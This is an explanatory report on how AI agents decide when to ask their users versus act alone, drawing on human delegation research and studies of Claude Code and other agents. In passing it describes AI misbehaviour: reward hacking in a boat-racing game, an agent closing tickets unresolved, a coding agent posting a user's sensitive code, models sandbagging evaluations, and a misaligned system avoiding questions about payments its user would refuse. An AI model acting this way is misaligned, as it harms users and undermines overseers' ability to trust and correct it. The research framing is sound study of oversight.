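Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often the company's coding agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask for clarification in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it asked in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%, according to a summary by Cosmic, a software company.

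| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
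| To get approval before acting | 11% | They had changed the requirements | 5% |

Claude Code most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches. This resembles the third degree on Oncken and Wass's scale of initiative, in which a subordinate makes a recommendation and waits for the answer. Requests for approval may look rare because Claude Code's default settings already require the user to approve each action, so it seldom needs to ask separately. People most often interrupted to supply context or corrections, which accounted for about a third of interruptions, and Claude Code could perhaps have asked for some of that information.

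Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Claude itself sorted the reasons into categories, because privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the conversations.

People supervised Claude Code differently as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have stopped checking every step and instead watched for problems. People who go on to complete 750 sessions may also have differed from the others from the start, for example by being more skilled programmers.

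Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and encourages other developers to do the same. It also argues against rules requiring people to approve every action an agent takes, because it thinks they would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. Anthropic sells AI agents and would benefit from fewer such rules, but its data show that many experienced users stop approving each step when they can.

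Someone who runs several agents may receive several questions at once. Wang and colleagues describe two coding agents that have both stopped to wait for the same person. One needs to know which time zone defines a business day for a sales report, and the other whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Wang and colleagues also cite an internal Anthropic study by Wilmers and others (2026), in which employees built tools to sort their agents' competing requests by urgency. The administrative assistants who sorted their managers' email did much the same job. At the restaurant-booking company OpenTable, customer-service agents follow escalation rules that managers can adjust when they are short of staff.

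### What people want to delegate

Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports that people delegated consequential tasks to Claude in more than half of the roughly 250,000 conversations in a study.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Each person rated how much of nine tasks from different parts of life they would want an AI system to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all). Travel (2.40) and communication (2.37) had the highest averages, and mental health and emotional support the lowest (1.51). Only 15% of all answers were for handing over the entire task, and 16% were for handing over none of it.

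Trust in the AI agent was the strongest predictor of wanting to delegate. People who worried more about privacy were no less willing to delegate once the analysis accounted for trust and other factors. On average, people trusted a human worker (3.41 out of 5) or a human-AI team (3.43) more than an AI agent alone (3.02). Most respondents had a positive attitude to AI, so the general public might want to delegate less.

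People who wanted at least some automation described in their own words how the AI should do the task. About 66% of their answers asked for help or suggestions, 48% asked the AI to carry out the work, and 26% asked for both. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that many people want the AI to do much of the work while they keep control of the important decisions. One respondent, for example, wanted the AI to arrange appointments but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment".

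But only 8.8% of the answers explicitly included a right to review, approve or override what the AI did. Some of the other respondents may have been happy without one, and others may have assumed that any sensible assistant would check before committing them to something. The survey had no question about which actions should need approval, so its results don't separate these two groups. An agent that receives an instruction with no mention of approval likewise can't tell whether the user is happy for it to go ahead or assumes it will check first.

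## Which findings carry over to AI assistants

Most research on delegation is about people, and some of its findings may not hold for AI assistants. We can predict whether a finding will carry over by looking at its cause. If the cause lies in the choice between asking and acting, such as the harm an error would do, or in the human principal, it remains when an AI replaces a human assistant. Findings that depend on the delegate's motives, career or memory need new evidence from AI assistants.

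Junior doctors hesitated to call seniors who might later write their references. An AI system needs no reference, so we shouldn't assume it will hesitate too, but the person it asks is just as busy.

| Finding | What it depends on | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| A delegate should ask when the expected loss from acting alone exceeds the cost of asking | The choice | Yes |
| The principal's attention is scarce | The principal | Yes |
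| Intent is hard to convey | The principal and the instructions | Yes |
| Principals are reluctant to give up control | The principal | Probably |
| The delegate on the spot knows more | What the delegate can observe | In part |
| Lists of escalation triggers lead to more reporting | The choice, but also the delegate's reluctance to call | In part |
| Principals trust a delegate more with experience | The principal, but also the delegate's memory and consistency | In part |
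| Delegates ask less for fear of looking incompetent | The delegate's career | Not directly |
| Delegates work harder when they have autonomy | The delegate's motives | Not directly |

Even findings about the principal need checking, because people may treat an AI differently. In the email study by Gruen and colleagues, participants left out their goals when they pretended their helper was a computer.

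### The choice and the principal

The expected-cost rule applies unchanged to an AI assistant, because a lost $3,000 deposit does the same harm whether a person or an AI paid it, but the rule's inputs may differ. An AI can check 20 calendars and 50 hotels in a few minutes, so it should usually search more before asking. Its estimate of its own chance of error may also be less reliable than a person's. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites research showing that AI models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong. An overconfident AI, like an overconfident person, will skip questions it should ask.

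Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a framework to help AI agents delegate more carefully to each other and to people. They drew much of it from research on human organizations and ran no experiments to test it. In their view, delegating a task also transfers authority and responsibility, and someone must remain accountable for the result. When a task fails, the response should depend mainly on whether the damage can be undone. The system can automatically reassign a reversible task, but if the task is irreversible and critical, it should stop the work or bring in a person. They would skip most of these arrangements for short, low-stakes tasks with predictable outcomes, because the overhead could exceed the task's value.

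One idea borrowed from research on human managers is the span of control, the number of subordinates a manager can supervise. This limit matters more with AI because assistants are so easy to add. If each question takes a manager 11 minutes, including the time to get back to work, an assistant who asks six questions a day takes up 66 minutes. Ten AI agents asking at the same rate would take up 11 hours.

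According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users who have to approve each command or file change develop approval fatigue and stop looking closely at what they approve. Each request then takes up their time without preventing many errors. Tomašev and colleagues would let low-stakes work go ahead without approval. When the system is more uncertain, they would make the human overseer decide more slowly, for example by requiring a reason for the decision.

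Principals will probably be reluctant to give up control to an AI too. In the laboratory experiments, people seemed to value control mainly because they wanted to rely on themselves, which is as much a reason to keep a decision from a machine as from a person. But those participants were delegating to people, and handing a decision to software may feel more like using a tool. Researchers could repeat the experiment with human and AI delegates, with identical odds and payments, and compare how much money participants would give up to keep the decision.

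### Incomplete instructions and the norms behind them

Intent is hard to convey because principals leave things out of their instructions, and they will do the same with an AI. Battalion commanders accepted only about half of their company commanders' responses, even though the company commanders had military training and a written statement of intent.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare an incomplete contract to the reward function that scores an AI system's behaviour during training. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game. The system learned to score highly by going round in circles, without finishing the race.

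They concede one apparent difference. Economists assume that human delegates have interests of their own and need incentives to put the principal's first. An AI system gets its goal from its designer, so in principle their goals are the same. In practice, the system pursues the goal as written, and wherever that differs from what the designer wanted, there is a conflict of interest, even though nobody gave the system a selfish motive. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is told to resolve customers' tickets quickly and closes them unresolved.

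Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also explain why a worker who is paid to move boxes walks around a vase. If the worker broke it, the employer might charge for the damage, other employers might hear about it, and the worker might feel guilty. They think the first two penalties would be difficult to apply to AI. But designers could build in something like guilt by making the system count an action as a loss when it predicts that people would judge the action wrong. The system would first have to learn to predict what a particular community objects to.

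In 2018 they were writing about a robot that knew little beyond its reward. Today's language models learn from human writing and can explain why people dislike broken vases. But an agent may know a norm and still violate it. For example, the coding agent that posted a user's sensitive code on a forum could presumably have explained why that was wrong.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also draw a warning from research on jobs with several parts. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary can work better. Likewise, it is easy to count the tasks an AI assistant completes and the questions it asks, but hard to measure whether the user would have wanted a say.

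### Asking too little without fear

A developer who rewards completed tasks and penalises questions could therefore train an assistant to ask too rarely, even though it has no reputation to protect. Suppose the assistant gets 1 point for a correct result and loses 0.2 for asking a question. If it would guess right 85% of the time, it averages 0.85 points by guessing and 0.8 by asking, so training favours guessing. That is fine when booking a hotel with a $50 cancellation fee, where the expected loss from guessing is $7.50. With a non-refundable $3,000 deposit, the expected loss is $450, but training still favours guessing because the points are the same.

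Developers are aware that AI assistants can ask too few questions or too many. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and the company uses it in training. It says Claude should ask for clarification when an instruction is genuinely ambiguous, but it also lists asking more questions than necessary on simple tasks among the habits that make Claude annoying. The effect on Claude depends on how well the scoring in training distinguishes necessary questions from unnecessary ones.

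Training can change how a model asks in either direction. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), a model had to work out which object a user was referring to. Before training, it was right 78% of the time, no better than the 79% when it never asked. Most of its questions were offers of help, such as adding an item to the cart, and few were about which object the user meant. After training on examples of ideal behaviour, it asked in all of the ambiguous cases and none of the clear ones.

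The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from the rewards it earns in practice conversations. In one run, the model stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 conversations. One run is weak evidence of a general tendency, but it shows that an assistant can lose the habit of asking even if it has no fear of embarrassment.

To measure how much ordinary training contributes to under-asking, a developer could train several copies of a model with different penalties for questions, then test them on tasks with known answers and varying stakes. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes a related design with simulated users. One assistant was rewarded for what it learned from a fixed number of answers, and another for what it could learn before an unknown time limit. The researchers expected that impatient users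 might teach an assistant to ask its most valuable questions first. Both assistants had to ask a set number of questions during training, so the design is better suited to testing which questions they ask than whether they ask at all.

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) offers a way to reward useful questions. The method removes the user's reply from the conversation and measures how much this lowers the probability that a separate, unchanging model assigns to the correct answer. A developer could use a measure like this to penalise needless questions without penalising useful ones.

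An AI might still behave as if it cared about its reputation. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which leading models detected that they were being evaluated, and others in which models deliberately underperformed on evaluations. To test this, researchers could give an agent the same tasks with and without a note that reviewers will count its questions. If the agent asked fewer necessary questions when given the note, it would be behaving much like a trainee who fears looking incompetent, though the cause might be different.

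Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a very capable AI's willingness to seek human input might indicate how closely its goals match the user's. A system with different goals loses more when a person overrules it, so it has more reason to avoid asking. But they warn against relying on the number of questions alone. A system with different goals could ask freely about the seating plan but not about a payment it expected the user to refuse, so researchers would need to check which actions it asked about.

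### Effort and conflicts of interest

Greater autonomy seems to improve people's performance mainly by motivating them, as in Aghion and Tirole's model. An AI assistant doesn't get tired of comparing hotels or have a personal stake in which one is chosen, so a manager has no obvious reason to give it more discretion just to make it work harder.

An AI assistant could still have picked up a similar pattern from human writing or from training. An experimenter could test this by telling one copy of an agent that a well-informed manager will make the final choice of hotel, and telling another that its own choice will stand. If both investigate the same number of hotels and make equally good recommendations, the effect of autonomy doesn't carry over.

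Conflicts of interest are also possible without human motives. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) describes a way to detect them whether or not the agent has intentions. Researchers compare the prices of what an assistant recommends to users whose data suggest they are rich and to users whose data suggest they are poor. If the richer users get more expensive recommendations even after telling the assistant to ignore their wealth, it is not choosing as they would want. Dessein's model requires the principal to know the direction and size of the delegate's bias, and such tests could measure both.

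### Local knowledge

Armies leave decisions to the officer on the spot because that officer can see things headquarters can't. By contrast, an AI assistant can often search records quickly but knows little beyond them. Askell and colleagues note that Claude often has limited context, can't always check claims or gather more information, and may have no trusted colleagues to consult. A human assistant might have heard from a coworker that last year's hotel overcharged the company, but an AI assistant can't find this in the records if nobody wrote it down.

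The AI may also rely on information the principal would have rejected. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that an agent reads sources its principal never sees, such as a seller's own web page. So an assistant with exactly the same goals as the manager may still book the wrong hotel. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) notes that delegates in general can act against the principal's wishes purely because the two have different information.

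The advantage of local knowledge therefore carries over only where the AI, rather than the principal, has that knowledge. In a large set of computer files, for example, the AI may know far more than the principal. To find out where this is true, researchers could give the same real tasks to an AI and to an experienced colleague, and have the principal judge both sets of decisions. They could then give the AI the colleague's unwritten knowledge and see how many of its errors disappear. If most do, the AI should ask more, or the principal should write more down.

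### Escalation triggers and trust

The trigger cards in the Harvard hospitals may have worked partly because they gave nervous residents an excuse to call, which an AI doesn't need. The cards also spared residents from judging whether an event mattered, and an AI that reliably follows the list would get the same benefit. The three models that Pochampally gave written policies nearly always followed them, but in those cases it was clear what the rule required. Agents may miss or misapply a rule more often when it is vaguer or the task is long.

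A trainee's own worry is a harder trigger to transfer, because an overconfident model will rarely report worry. A developer could test triggers by running agents with and without a list of them on long tasks that contain both listed and unlisted problems. The test should count needless questions as well as missed problems, both listed and unlisted. A list could do harm if the agent treated everything not on it as safe.

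As a manager gets to know a human assistant, the assistant also learns, and remains the same person from week to week. An AI assistant may not remember last month's corrections, and its developer may replace the underlying model overnight. The trust a user developed in the old model may not suit the new one. Researchers could measure how often people check an agent's work, and how often the agent is wrong, before and after such a change. If errors rise but checking doesn't, users are relying too much on their experience with the old model.

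AI systems can build up a shared record much faster than people can. A human assistant who has made 20 bookings without a mistake could still have an error rate as high as about 14%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. If copies of one model have made 10,000 similar bookings without a mistake, the limit falls to about 0.03%.

Tomašev and colleagues would use such records to give agents authority gradually. New agents would have spending caps and close oversight, and agents with good records would have more freedom. They note that an agent could build up a good record by accepting only easy tasks. A record of a thousand free cancellations is weak evidence of how an agent would handle a non-refundable deposit.

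### One error in thousands of copies

Suppose 1,000 human assistants each have an independent 2% chance of misreading a certain instruction. About 20 will misread it, and almost certainly fewer than 40. If 1,000 copies of one AI model have the same 2% chance but always read the instruction the same way, there is a 98% chance that none misread it and a 2% chance that all do. The average number of errors is still 20.

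The expected-cost rule gives each user the same answer in both cases. But the developer has more to worry about, because 1,000 errors at once may do more than 50 times as much harm as 20. For example, if 1,000 companies pay deposits to the same fraudulent hotel, the money may be gone before anyone notices a pattern. That would justify having the assistant ask somewhat more questions about unusual payments than any single user would want.

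Askell and colleagues warn that Claude can repeat an error across conversations, and they want it to think of its responses as policies for everyone who might send the same message. Tomašev and colleagues add that if many agents depend on a few underlying models, one fault could set off a chain of failures. Neither paper measures how often copies share a mistake. Real copies differ more than those in the example, because they see different information and their answers vary partly by chance. Researchers could give the same unclear instructions to many people and to many runs of a model, then count how often two people, or two runs, make the same mistake.

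The answer would also show how useful it is for one copy to check another's work. In the Australian military exercise, three subordinates largely agreed with each other and disagreed with their commander. Copies of one model may be even more likely to agree on a wrong interpretation. But a developer who finds the error can correct every copy at once, while an employer can't do that with 1,000 people.

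### Who bears the loss

Askell and colleagues compare Claude to an experienced senior professional, whom people trust to use judgment instead of following a checklist. Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, object that professionals earn this trust partly by being accountable. A client can sue them, an employer can fire them, and they can lose their licence. An AI faces none of these penalties, so the loss from a bad decision falls on the user, a company or a third party.

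Under agency law, a principal can normally recover losses from an agent who exceeded their authority, but an AI has no money to pay. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) cites the legal scholar Noam Kolt, who points out that it is also hard to establish what an AI agent knew and should have disclosed, and that the limits of its authority may be unclear.

The lack of penalties could also affect how much an assistant asks. Needless questions annoy customers and lose business for the developer, who may pay nothing when a customer loses a deposit. Developers would then have a reason to build assistants that ask less than users want. Customers who lose money may also leave, so the size of this effect is uncertain. A good test would compare how often an assistant asks about payments before and after its developer agrees to cover unauthorised ones.

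Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks" for long chains of agents. These are points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the user for new authority. The first option protects the user only if a company or insurer covers the agent's liability. Tomašev and colleagues also warn against putting a person into the chain mainly to take the blame, without real control over the result. A manager who approves 60 requests a day without reading them is close to that position.

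Penalties are only one way to prevent losses. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) recommends limiting what agents can do, as well as designing better incentives. An assistant whose payment card has a $500 limit can't lose a $3,000 deposit, even if it has no reason to be careful.

### Objections to borrowing from human delegation

Some of the main objections come from a debate about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a future in which AI systems gain influence until people lose control. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this fear does not fit the large literature on agents who fail their principals. Stuart Armstrong answered in *And the AI would have got away with it too if* that most of that literature is relevant only if institutions or rivals can stop AI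 systems from abusing their position.

In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) concluded that principal-agent research provides little evidence either way about AI risk. Small changes in a model's assumptions can change its results completely. Most models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, which rules out unpleasant surprises. Economists also rarely study agents who are more capable than their principals. After an extensive search, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent.

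Some commenters defended the economic approach. One argued that economists could add surprises to their models. The economists Carlier and Davidson consulted had thought the conclusions of such models would follow too directly from the assumptions to teach much, but the commenter replied that simple models can still be useful, as supply and demand shows. Another commenter said it doesn't matter whether courts could enforce a contract with a powerful AI, because the "contract" is really the motivation people build into it. That argument holds only if training produces the intended motivation, and the boat that never finished its race is a reason to doubt that it will.

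For everyday questions about bookings and payments, the objection about fragile models is strongest against results such as Dessein's, which depend on the size of the conflict of interest and on who knows what. It is much weaker against the expected-cost rule, which depends only on the chance of an error, the harm the error would do and the burden of asking.

Another objection is that information gaps are temporary, because engineers can inspect an AI system in a way no manager can inspect an employee. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* responds that even someone who could observe a model's internal states could not reliably infer its intentions from them.

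Wimmer and colleagues also doubt that a language model exercises judgment at all, since it produces text by predicting what comes next. If they are right, explanations based on a human delegate's reasoning may not apply to the model. But researchers can still record whether an assistant asked before paying a deposit and whether the user thinks it should have.
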